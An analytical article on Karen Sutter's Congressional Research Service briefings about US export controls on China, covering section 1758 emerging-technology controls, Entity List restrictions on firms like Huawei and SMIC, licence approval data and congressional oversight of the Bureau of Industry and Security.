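# Karen M. Sutter's Congressional Research Service analysis of US export controls on technology to China

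## Karen Sutter, the Congressional Research Service and how US export controls work

Karen M. Sutter works on Asian trade and finance for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress. Since 2020 she has written, alone or with a colleague, a series of briefings on US export controls and China. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. The controls she covers apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips and some aerospace technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Congress passed the law behind them in 2018, and Sutter writes for the members and staff who judge how well BIS is carrying it out.

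According to her biography at FPRI, a foreign policy think tank, Sutter has worked on US-Asia policy for more than 30 years. She led research and consulting at the US-China Business Council, a group of American companies that do business in China, and directed the Asia programme at the Atlantic Council, another think tank. In government, she was a senior China analyst at the CIA and an adviser on investment security at the Treasury, which chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS reviews foreign investments for national security risk. She also directed strategy and analysis at the Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis. In her export control briefings, she repeatedly discusses the link with investment review, probably in part because of her Treasury job.

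### What CRS does, and what Sutter has written there

CRS began in 1914 as a reference unit inside the Library of Congress, and Congress turned it into a research service in 1970. Only members of Congress and their staffs can ask it for work, and much of that work is confidential, so the public reports are only part of its output. The Congressional Research Service (2011) explained that Congress needs such a body because the executive has far more information, and a Congress that depended on the executive "could become its captive in practice." In export licensing, for example, BIS holds the licence records, and Congress mostly sees what BIS chooses or has to report.

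Sutter's general briefing on the export control system, IF11627, is an In Focus, which the Library of Congress (2019) describes as a two-page, executive-level document. She and Ian Fergusson wrote the first version, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Control Reforms and China* (2020), published on 21 August 2020, and revised it in January 2021. Christopher Casey then replaced Fergusson as co-author for the fifth version, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), published on 24 March 2022. As of October 2025, the Congressional Research Service had posted no newer version, so the briefing predates the broad chip controls of October 2022. Its trade figures are for 2020.

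Sutter alone wrote a longer report on chips, R48642. She finished the first version on 22 August 2025, and the latest version, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), followed on 19 September. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* still referred readers to R48642 for information on chip controls.

Her newest text in this area is *Section 301 and China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service In Focus (IF12958) updated on 20 August 2026, again under her name alone. It discusses whether the United States should impose tariffs on older-generation Chinese chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law for retaliating against unfair foreign trade practices. It mentions export controls as one of several other tools that Congress might promote.

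### How to read a CRS briefing

CRS makes no policy recommendations. The U.S. Code requires its staff to work "without partisan bias" and guarantees them "complete research independence," and people have disagreed about how much room that leaves for conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service* relays former CRS specialist Richard Grimmett's point that the law forbids partisan bias but does not require neutrality. On his reading, an analyst may take a side if the evidence supports it. The same article includes the reply that Grimmett assumed Congress wants independent criticism on divisive issues, which it may not.

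Sutter's prose is careful, and small phrases matter. When she writes "some experts contend" or "some argue," she is reporting somebody else's view without endorsing it. "Arguably" marks an inference that she and her co-author are making. Each briefing ends with "Issues for Congress," a list of things Congress could do or look into. Listing an item doesn't mean that Sutter or CRS favours it.

The same claim can shift between these registers. In 2020 Fergusson and Sutter wrote that the lack of new technology controls "arguably impedes" Congress's reforms of investment review. In 2022 Sutter and Casey wrote that the slow pace of new controls, "some argue, could impede" those reforms. BIS had still set few new controls by then, so the more cautious wording did not reflect an improvement in the agency's record, and it should not be read as a change of mind.

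In her 2025 chip report, Sutter notes that some stakeholders want the controls on advanced chips removed, but none of the options she lists for Congress would loosen a control. They include writing existing BIS rules into law, demanding more data from BIS and considering whether further controls are needed. Although the list isn't a recommendation, it reflects a judgment about which options to include.

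### The law behind the controls

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Since 1940 Congress has delegated part of that power to the President so that he can control exports. Before 2018, these delegations generally had expiry dates. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents then kept the controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

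The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, ended that arrangement. The 2020 briefing describes ECRA as having "restored legislative authority" to the President. The 2022 version's wording, "reestablished nonemergency authority," is better because presidents had continued to control exports without a permanent law written for the purpose.

Congress attached conditions to the new authority, which it can use in oversight to judge how BIS performs. ECRA required the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies," the new or basic technologies essential to national security. BIS must consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get a similar product of comparable quality from outside the United States. If a Chinese company can buy an equally good product elsewhere, a control hurts the American seller and achieves little.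 In licensing decisions, officials must also consider foreign parties with a significant ownership interest in the deal and the effect on the US defence industrial base.

### One export, step by step

Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, is a good example because the rules for selling it to China changed in January 2026 while the chip stayed the same.

The seller first works out which agency is in charge. The State Department licenses weapons exports, though the United States has prohibited arms sales to China since 1989. The H200 has civilian and military uses, so BIS controls its export under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules it uses to carry out ECRA.

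The seller next checks the chip's technical specifications against the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of dual-use items that may need a licence. The H200 is on the list. An item that falls under BIS's jurisdiction but isn't on the list is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no licence. EAR99 covers a lot of harmless trade, but according to the Congressional Research Service's 2022 briefing, it also includes technologies that may be sensitive given China's dual-use programmes. ECRA requires BIS to work with the Defense Department on these classifications because they can determine whether anyone reviews a sale.

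Whether the seller of a listed item needs a licence depends on where the item is going and why BIS controls it. Items that BIS controls for national security reasons also appear on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries about what to restrict. Under the regulations, licence applications for these items face a presumption of denial if the export would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military.

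Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies and organisations to which exports need a licence, and the requirement typically covers everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. An ordinary EAR99 component may therefore need a licence if it goes to a listed Chinese company but not if it goes to an unlisted one. BIS also keeps a separate list of military end users.

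The seller also has to consider how the buyer will use the item, because a military use can require a licence even if the buyer isn't on any list. Here the rules depend on what exporters know about their customers. BIS publishes warning signs that oblige exporters to ask questions, but as Sutter notes in the 2025 report, this "knowledge" standard limits how far a company is liable for where its product ends up.

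Even when an export would otherwise need a licence, BIS may have waived the requirement. Before May 2020 it did so for items controlled for national security reasons that were going to civilian aerospace, computing and semiconductor users in China. Most US exports to China involve no licence application.

If the seller has to apply, BIS chairs the review and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part. Disagreements go first to an operating committee that BIS also chairs, and can be escalated from there. Some critics say this process lets BIS determine the outcome of disputed China cases. BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. The chance of approval depends on the review policy for the item. Some items carry a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless they find a reason to approve, while others are reviewed case by case without that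 presumption.

The H200 chip has been subject to both policies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), by Sutter's colleagues Christopher Zirpoli and Jennifer Elsea, describes. Until January 2026 BIS applied a presumption of denial to the chip, which some lawyers describe as "effectively barring" its export. On 15 January BIS moved it to case-by-case review, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first. BIS made this change by agency rule, though Congress had passed no new law and China's military ambitions had presumably not changed since December. That degree of discretion explains why CRS keeps raising the question of how closely Congress follows licensing decisions.

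US export controls still apply when a buyer re-exports an item to another country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods that factories abroad make with US technology, software or equipment. The controls extend to know-how too, so a US company may need a licence to release controlled technology to a Chinese national.

### Sutter's premise: a line that Chinese policy blurs

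Asking about the buyer and use helps only if officials can tell a civilian customer from a military one. Sutter starts from the premise that Chinese policy makes this hard, and she bases this on three parts of that policy.

Made in China 2025 is a set of industrial plans that China's State Council issued in 2015. The plans cover ten sectors and set targets for Chinese firms' share of the home market, such as 80% for high-performance computers and 70% for industrial robots. One way to reach the targets is to obtain technology from foreign companies. Sutter's latest statement of her premise is in the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (updated 1 June 2026), where she describes the favoured industries as reflecting "co-developed" civilian and military priorities. Military-civil fusion, China's policy of using commercial technology for military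 development and military technology for commercial development, links these priorities more directly. Chinese rules and informal pressure often require a foreign company to take a Chinese partner, usually a state firm or the government itself, which may end up owning or controlling the technology the company brings in.

For example, suppliers to Boeing and Airbus have formed partnerships with Chinese state firms and transferred technology to them for the C919, a Chinese passenger jet. An exporter can truthfully say that the customer is making a civilian aircraft and that the technology is for civilian use, but BIS can't tell from this what the state partner will do with the know-how a few years later. BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed users in China, which makes it difficult to check afterwards.

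Sutter has grown more direct about this over time. In the 2020 briefing, she wrote that "some experts" contended that China's approach challenges "a core tenet" of the US system. In 2022, she wrote that some experts said it "may challenge" the system. By 2025, she was stating in her own voice that Chinese policies complicate BIS's work by "obfuscating military and civilian entities and functions," with a footnote citing a chapter she wrote.

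In her chapter "Foreign Technology Transfer Through Commerce," in *China's Quest for Foreign Technology* (edited by Hannas and Tatlow, 2021), Sutter argues that the Chinese government has long used trade and investment ties to obtain the foreign technology it considers critical, and that it has sought more advanced and specialised technology as China's market has grown. She adds that since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the government has distorted the normal use of antitrust, standards and procurement rules. Her argument is directly relevant to licensing because it is about business deals more than spying, and BIS approves business deals.

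Sutter's 2025 footnote cites her own work, which isn't improper but adds no independent support for the premise. The Chinese plans themselves and the joint venture requirements support it better. They are strong evidence of what Beijing wants, but much weaker evidence of results. Sutter writes of "potentially increasing risks" in 2022 and of "raising risks" in 2025, but her briefings don't estimate how many civilian exports have ended up helping China's military, so the share of sensitive exports that have done so could be large or small.

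If officials can't rely on the distinction between civilian and military customers, Congress needs to check whether the executive branch is controlling the right technologies, whether its restrictions on named Chinese companies remain effective despite the licences the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants, and whether its limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools keep them out of China.

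## Deciding which technologies to control

Most of the Commerce Control List consists of items that the United States and other exporting countries have already agreed to restrict. A technology too new for anyone to have assessed can therefore go to China without a licence. Congress wrote section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to close that gap.

### What section 1758 requires

The President must set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify emerging and foundational technologies that existing control lists don't cover. Under the U.S. Code, officials have to weigh how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. They draw on classified information and on what CFIUS has learned from reviewing investments, and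 they must give the public a chance to comment.

Commerce must then control each technology the process identifies. It can choose how strictly, but it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including China, which is under a US arms embargo. It can act at once through interim controls, for example by telling a single company that it now needs a licence. It doesn't have to require a licence when an American company sells a finished product that it generally offers its customers. The State Department must also propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regime, one of four groups of exporting countries that keep common control lists. If the regime hasn't added the technology after three years, the US agency in charge may decide whether to keep controlling it unilaterally.

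Section 1758 sets no deadline for identifying technologies. Congress receives a report on the actions taken at least every 180 days, but the law doesn't require BIS to list the technologies it considered and rejected, so committees would have to request that list.

Whether a control limits a technology's spread depends largely on foreign availability, and ECRA changed how BIS judges it. Fergusson and Sutter's 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing describes the change as a greater focus on quality. Suppose an American program finds vehicles in satellite images far more reliably than its nearest foreign rival. A Chinese buyer could get such a program elsewhere, which gives BIS a reason not to control the American one if availability is the only test. But the buyer couldn't get one of comparable quality, so there is still a case for a control if officials consider quality. That may change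 within a year if the rival catches up.

ECRA also gave the Defense Department a stronger vote on licences, besides its role in classifying products. Commerce could previously cast the deciding vote to approve a licence over other agencies' objections. According to Fergusson and colleagues, a majority of the agencies must now agree when the licence is for an emerging or foundational technology. BIS therefore gives up some power over licensing each time it identifies such a technology.

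### AI in the process, 2018 to 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking for public comment in a notice published on 19 November 2018, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The 2020 briefing dates this request to October 2018, which seems to be a slip. The notice listed 14 broad categories in which BIS would look for technologies to control. One was AI and machine learning, with 11 examples that included computer vision, natural language processing, AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. Industry groups urged BIS to keep any controls narrow.

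The first AI control was very narrow. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) restricted exports of software for training a neural network to identify objects such as houses or vehicles in geospatial imagery, requiring a licence for every country except Canada. The rule covered a program only if it let the user mark examples of the object through a graphical interface, standardised their scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and found further objects by matching patterns of rotation.

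The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the software in a temporary class that lasts one year. It can extend this classification twice, provided the United States has proposed the control to a multilateral regime. The United States proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which held no formal meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS gave this explanation in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), when it extended the control for a third year. According to a BIS table, the software reverts to EAR99 on 6 January 2023 unless the bureau acts.

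It isn't clear that this control belongs to the section 1758 process. In *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the law firm Akin Gump called it a holding measure, not the kind of AI control Congress had in mind when it passed ECRA. BIS later described it as consistent with section 1758.

### Had BIS really set few controls?

Fergusson and Sutter wrote in August 2020 that BIS had "only issued a few determinations" on emerging technologies. In March 2022, Sutter and Casey wrote in their Congressional Research Service briefing that BIS had established "few new controls." In *Jeremy Pelter Testimony* (2021), Pelter, the bureau's acting head, counted 37 emerging technologies that BIS had identified and controlled in four rules, which seems to contradict these descriptions. The items that Fergusson and colleagues had listed three months before his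 testimony also total 37.

| Rule | Technologies | What BIS controlled | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Including microwave transistors and some post-quantum cryptography | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| January 2020 | 1 | Geospatial image-analysis software | BIS alone |
| June 2020 | 25 | 24 precursor chemicals and one type of cultivation chamber | Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) |
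| October 2020 | 6 | Including software and know-how for making advanced chips | Wassenaar Arrangement |

BIS had controlled 31 technologies in three rules when the first briefing appeared, and at least 37 by the second. But 24 of these are individual chemicals from a single decision, and 36 of the 37 went through the multilateral regimes, where BIS had done much of this work before ECRA. Some of the 36 may have begun as American proposals, which would count in the bureau's favour. The exception is the geospatial software, which BIS controlled without a regime's agreement. Congress wanted a process that would find what existing lists had missed, and by that measure "few" was a fair description, perhaps even generous.

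The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later added controls on four marine toxins in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). BIS (2023) also proposed a control on machines that make peptides, the short chains of amino acids used in many drugs. Separate chip rules, which began in October 2022, brought the AI chips on the 2018 list under control.

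Pelter was testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security implications of trade with China, and was answering critics who had been much blunter than Sutter. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), by one of the commission's analysts, had concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities." Two and a half years after its notice, BIS still had no finished list of emerging technologies. It had waited until August 2020 to ask about foundational technologies, and then asked the public how to define the term. Its technical advisory committee, which under ECRA should meet at least every 120 days, first met under its new mandate in May 2020. Rafaelof cites Fergusson and Sutter, so this criticism isn't entirely independent of Sutter's.

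Pelter replied that there would never be a separate list, because BIS adds new technologies to the Commerce Control List. He was right about the law's wording, because section 1758 calls for identifying and controlling technologies and doesn't mention a list. He also explained the pace by saying that the agencies that fund new research usually have little to do with export controls, and that it is hard to write a clear rule for a technology when nobody knows which breakthroughs will work. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that he took the criticism "to heart" but would not abandon multilateral work just to publish controls faster.

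ECRA doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational" technologies or require BIS to treat them differently, but the bureau had run separate rounds of comment on each. In May 2022, two months after Sutter and Casey's briefing, BIS dropped the distinction, acknowledging in its *Commerce Control List* (2022) that sorting technologies into the two groups had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls." The marine toxins, for example, occur in nature, so they could count as foundational, but the new methods of synthesising them could count as emerging. BIS now calls everything it identifies a "Section 1758 technology." It had spent three and a half years on a distinction that the law never required, which supports the critics' view that it moved too slowly.

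### Why missing controls weakened investment review

Congress passed ECRA together with a law that let CFIUS review some foreign investments that don't give the investor control of the company. Fergusson and Sutter explain that CFIUS can act on such an investment in a technology company only if the company's technology is subject to export controls.

A Chinese fund could buy 5% of an American start-up and gain access to its technical work. If BIS has identified the start-up's technology under section 1758, the law treats it as a "critical technology" and CFIUS can review the deal. If the technology is still EAR99, the fund can learn about it as an investor, and the start-up can usually also export it without a licence.

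The gap in BIS's controls began to matter more in October 2020, when the Treasury started using the export control lists instead of industry categories to decide which investors in technology had to notify CFIUS. After that, investors had no duty to file on the basis of a technology that BIS hadn't yet controlled. Under the earlier pilot scheme, which covered 27 industries, CFIUS had received 94 filings in 2019, according to Rafaelof.

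It is hard to tell how many worrying deals went unreviewed. Rafaelof cites an estimate that foreigners invested just over $17 billion in US AI start-ups across 2019 and 2020. This is a poor measure of those deals because it includes investors from friendly countries and doesn't separate out the technologies that BIS might have controlled. CFIUS also kept other powers. In May 2020, it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although BIS had not yet settled on any robotics control from its 2018 list. The evidence supports CRS's use of the word "impede", but not a stronger claim.

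### Acting alone or waiting for allies

Pelter's main defence was that controls work best when other countries adopt them too, and ECRA's statement of policy includes the same principle. He added that an American company that loses sales to foreign rivals also loses revenue that would have funded research.

His evidence came from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, while other countries kept them under dual-use rules. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, and companies blamed the stricter rules for an average of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales in 2003–2006. One respondent to a later BIS survey called American firms "the supplier of last choice."

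The satellite case shows that industry's fear is reasonable, but it probably overstates what a section 1758 control would cost. The weapons rules required licences for every country and covered foreign satellites with any American parts. Section 1758 requires a licence only for embargoed countries, so BIS could restrict sales to China without restricting sales to Germany or Japan. The sales figures also come from companies that wanted looser rules.

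Waiting also has a drawback, because Chinese buyers can keep buying while the regimes deliberate, which may take a long time. Wolf (2021), who used to run export administration at Commerce, pointed out in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* that, with rare exceptions, only the United States has broad legal authority to use export controls for more than traditional non-proliferation. If he is right, an ally may share Washington's worry about military-civil fusion but have no law that lets it act. That weakens the case for waiting, but it also makes the ally's companies more likely to pick up the orders American firms lose.

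As a compromise, Section 1758 lets BIS control a technology first and seek agreement afterwards. BIS tried this with the geospatial software, and two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement had still not decided on it. BIS also proposed a unilateral control on the marine toxins in May 2022, but it didn't control them until January 2023, in a rule that carried out Australia Group decisions. Toxins fit that group's purpose, but no regime is as obvious a fit for AI. Pelter also warned that in many emerging fields the United States is only one of several leaders and China is close behind. A unilateral control achieves little in those fields. The case for acting early is strongest where American products are clearly better, and there the comparable-quality test already supports a control.

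### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a far broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sutter's 2025 Congressional Research Service report, the rule sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to stop China from getting advanced chips and computing power through other countries. The United States and 18 partners were in the first tier and needed no licences. Most other countries were in the second, where data centres could seek approval in advance and BIS capped the total computing power each company could have in each country. China, Russia and North Korea were in the third, where licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

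BIS also used the rule to control AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The rule restricted exports of a closed model's weights, which its developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Sutter lists this among the actions that loosened controls. In July the administration set out to promote exports of American AI, including chips and models, to allied countries.

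By 2026, the threshold of 10^26 training operations for controlling model weights would have excluded many new models. The AI company Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of the models it released that year with fewer operations than that.

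## Restricting named Chinese companies and checking the licences

Officials have to define a technology before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control it, and that can take years. Naming a company is quicker, and since 2018 the US government has increasingly used the Entity List to restrict particular Chinese buyers. The effect of these restrictions depends on what the listed companies can still buy.

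### How a company gets listed

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the government list foreign parties that it considers a threat to US national security and foreign policy, and restrict exports to them. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. The committee can list a company that poses a significant risk of acting against US interests, even if it has not yet done so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish the listing without first asking for comments. A listed company may ask to be removed, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the paperwork takes about 15 hours.

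Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. Many entries carry a presumption of denial, though BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still approve such applications case by case. Other entries are looser. Sutter and Casey observe in their 2022 Congressional Research Service briefing that narrow technology thresholds and partial listings appear to help some US technology reach listed firms.

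### Four companies and what they could still buy

The Entity List entry for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, requires a licence for everything under BIS's jurisdiction. It sets a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make the most advanced chips, and officials review the rest case by case. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Sutter and Casey wrote that the restrictions on SMIC applied below 10 nm and let trade at 14 nm and above continue. Sutter's 2025 report goes further and states, not quite correctly, that technology at 14 nm and above "does not require a license."

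In practice the difference was small, because BIS approved nearly all the SMIC applications for which Congress has published data. The word "uniquely" left a larger gap, because a machine that can make both 14 nm and 7 nm chips isn't uniquely required for either. In December 2024, four years after it listed SMIC, BIS added controls on tools that serve both older and advanced production.

BIS guidance on Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, restricted 5G technology but not 4G, cloud computing or even 6G, which was still at the research stage.

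Honor was Huawei's 5G phone business until November 2020, when Huawei sold it to a Chinese government consortium. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report, Huawei reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities to Honor. BIS didn't list Honor, and by June 2021 it was launching a phone with chips from Qualcomm, an American supplier. Huawei lost a business in the sale, so the restrictions had some effect. But if the engineers and designs also went to Honor, much of the business BIS had tried to restrict could buy American technology again within months.

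ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It was not on the list when Sutter wrote in September 2025, so it could buy American chipmaking tools that a listed company would have needed a licence for. CXMT also reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall below the thresholds in BIS's October 2022 rules.

The Entity List has many other gaps. In June 2020 the Defense Department named 20 Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Ten weren't on the Entity List, and BIS had listed only parts of some others. Unlisted firms can also buy for listed ones. Some of the companies BIS added in September 2025 faced charges of supplying SMIC with controlled chipmaking tools. A listed company can also try sellers in other countries. Wolf (2024) pointed out in *Testimony before the US-China Economic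 and Security Review Commission* that no other country restricts exports because the buyer is on the US Entity List. The foreign direct product rule closes part of that gap, but only for goods made with US technology.

### What the 2020 trade figures measure

US exports to China came to $124.6 billion in 2020. Items on the Commerce Control List made up $22.6 billion of that, of which $22.1 billion (97.9%) was exported without a licence and $478 million with one.

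The 97.9% includes exports that never needed a licence as well as those that BIS exempted, because many items are on the list for reasons that don't apply to China. Items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, for example, typically need no licence to go there. The Congressional Research Service's first briefing, by Fergusson and Sutter, gives separate figures for exemptions in 2019. Of $106.6 billion in exports to China that year, $1.7 billion required a licence in principle, and BIS exempted $1.2 billion of it. Exemptions therefore covered about 70% of the trade that the licensing rules caught, but only about 1% of all exports to China.

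In 2020 BIS ended the waiver for national-security items going to civilian customers in China. If Sutter's premise is right, a waiver that depended on telling civilian from military buyers was a weak point, and ending it let officials review these sales. But the change can't have made much difference overall. Even if every exemption in 2019 had been a civilian-use waiver, ending them all would have brought only $1.2 billion of trade under review. The 2020 figures cover months before and after the change, so they don't show its effect. BIS has published no annual report on trade with China since 2022, which makes later comparisons hard.

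The 2022 briefing also gives figures for licence applications. BIS reviewed $112 billion in licences for exports to China in 2020, up from $6.9 billion in 2019, and denied "2.2% ($471 million)." The percentage doesn't match the dollar amounts, because $471 million is 0.4% of $112 billion.

The 2.2% may be a share of applications. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) reported that BIS approved 2,652 applications for China in 2020, or 94% of the total. That implies about 2,800 applications, and 2.2% of them would be roughly 60 denials, which is plausible.

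The $471 million is harder to explain. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, put the value of denied China licences at $0.69 million in fiscal 2020 and $291.6 million in fiscal 2021. Those two fiscal years cover all of calendar 2020, but their combined total is well short of $471 million. CSET's figures also show BIS denying more by value than it approved in fiscal 2021, which is inconsistent with the more than $100 billion it approved for Huawei and SMIC alone that year. Until BIS reconciles these numbers, counts of applications are safer to rely on than dollar values.

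### The Huawei and SMIC licences

The $100 billion figure comes from BIS data for November 2020 to April 2021, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. The information on denials comes from Export Compliance Daily (2021).

| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
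| Denied | 2 | 1 |

The licences approved for the two companies in less than six months add up to $103 billion. Total US exports to China were only $124.6 billion in 2020. Worldwide, exporters shipped $6.5 billion of goods under BIS licences that year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The $6.5 billion leaves out software and know-how, and companies can use a licence over several years, but neither could plausibly explain a gap this large, so most of the $103 billion was probably never going to ship.

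BIS has given critics much the same explanation. According to Export Compliance Daily, it said that the values are exporters' "good faith estimates" and that "a substantial number of licenses are not fully utilized." It added that many of the approvals followed licensing policies the government had set for the two companies in 2019 and 2020.

According to a breakdown on the legal news site Mondaq, 80 of the 113 Huawei approvals were for EAR99 items and another 25 were for items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. An unlisted Chinese company could normally have bought all of these without a licence, so the approvals look less reckless than they do from the headline figure alone. They could still be harmful, since some EAR99 technology may be sensitive in China's hands, and the government listed Huawei because it considered the company a risk.

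### Do high approval rates mean lax licensing?

BIS approved about 69% of the Huawei licence applications if returned applications are counted, and 98% if they aren't. It approved about 91% of the SMIC applications, even counting those it returned. Critics of BIS have treated rates like these as evidence that the Entity List restricts very little.

Wolf, now a lawyer at Akin, thinks this is the wrong test. Companies read the licensing policy before they apply, and they generally don't pay to prepare an application they expect to be denied. Hardly anyone applies to sell China an item for military use, so those sales never appear in the statistics as denials. The State Department similarly denied only 0.7% of applications for weapons exports in fiscal 2021, according to CSET. Wolf's rule of thumb is that an approval rate below 90% means officials are being stricter than the written policy.

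He also objects to calling a licence a "waiver," because the government requires licences for more sales than it intends to refuse so that it can examine them first. He thinks people who dislike an approval should generally criticise the policy in the regulations rather than the individual decision.

Wolf is right that an approval rate alone can't show that BIS is lax, though it can't show that BIS is careful either. His distinction between policy and decisions is a weaker defence of the bureau than it may seem, because BIS writes the regulations. If SMIC's applications succeeded because the policy favoured approval, Congress should ask why the policy was so generous. Wolf himself told the commission that BIS lacks the resources to evaluate properly whether most of its controls are effective.

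### When agencies disagree

The four departments that review licence applications agree on most of them. When they don't, the case can go to the Operating Committee, whose BIS chair makes the decision. An agency that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where the four departments have one vote each, usually cast by assistant secretaries. Further appeals can go to a cabinet-level board and, in theory, the President. BIS processed 41,446 applications in fiscal 2021. The agencies took 568 of them to the Operating Committee and 80 to the Advisory Committee.

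The 2020 briefing included the complaint that BIS can decide disputed China cases. The 2022 briefing listed the Operating Committee's voting structure and BIS's role as chair among the issues for Congress. Wolf, who chaired the Advisory Committee from 2010 to 2017, replies that its votes were almost always unanimous. He adds that BIS has issued only licences that the other departments either agreed to or chose not to escalate.

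However, a department that doesn't escalate a case may still disagree with the decision. The chair's decision stands unless another department is willing to use an assistant secretary's time to overturn it. This gives BIS an advantage in ordinary cases, even though the other departments can outvote it in important ones. Wolf's counts also cover applications for all countries. Only 1.4% of them went to the Operating Committee, but if most of those disputes were about China, the rate for China would be much higher. Congress could settle this by asking BIS for the China cases separately, with each department's position at every stage.

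Giving the other departments more say would probably slow down a process exporters already find slow. The US-China Business Council, where Sutter once worked, surveyed its members about licence delays in August 2026. The opinion piece *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that 82% of the affected companies in the survey said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These companies want to sell, and a rival that is ready to take an order may not have a product of comparable quality, which is what ECRA tells BIS to consider.

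### Getting licence data to Congress

In 2020 Fergusson and Sutter suggested that Congress might want regular reports, perhaps quarterly, with details on the final users and on firms tied to military-civil fusion. In 2025 Congress passed a more modest version, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (Public Law 119-34), which requires an annual report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each application, BIS must give the applicant, the item, the final user and its location, the estimated value, the decision and the submission date. It must also give the date, place and result of each end-use check, in which officials verify what happened to an export.

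Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) notes that the committees could already get all this information on request. The minority party can also ask, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in July 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The new law requires BIS to report without being asked, which helps when committees don't know what to ask for.

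The report has two large gaps. It covers only companies on the Entity List or BIS's military end-user list, so applications to sell to an unlisted firm such as Honor don't appear. And BIS doesn't have to say whether the goods shipped, why it approved the sales or which departments objected. The report's values will also be estimates, like those in the Huawei data.

The first report was due by 19 August 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that BIS had delivered it. BIS may have done so without announcing it, because everything except the aggregate statistics is confidential. A committee can release the confidential parts only if it decides that secrecy is "contrary to the national interest."

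In November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used his powers under ECRA to publish some licence records for AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. A simple approval rate would hide the differences between companies. Alibaba sought 948,950 chips and got 75,000, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), while Tencent got all 150,000 it sought.

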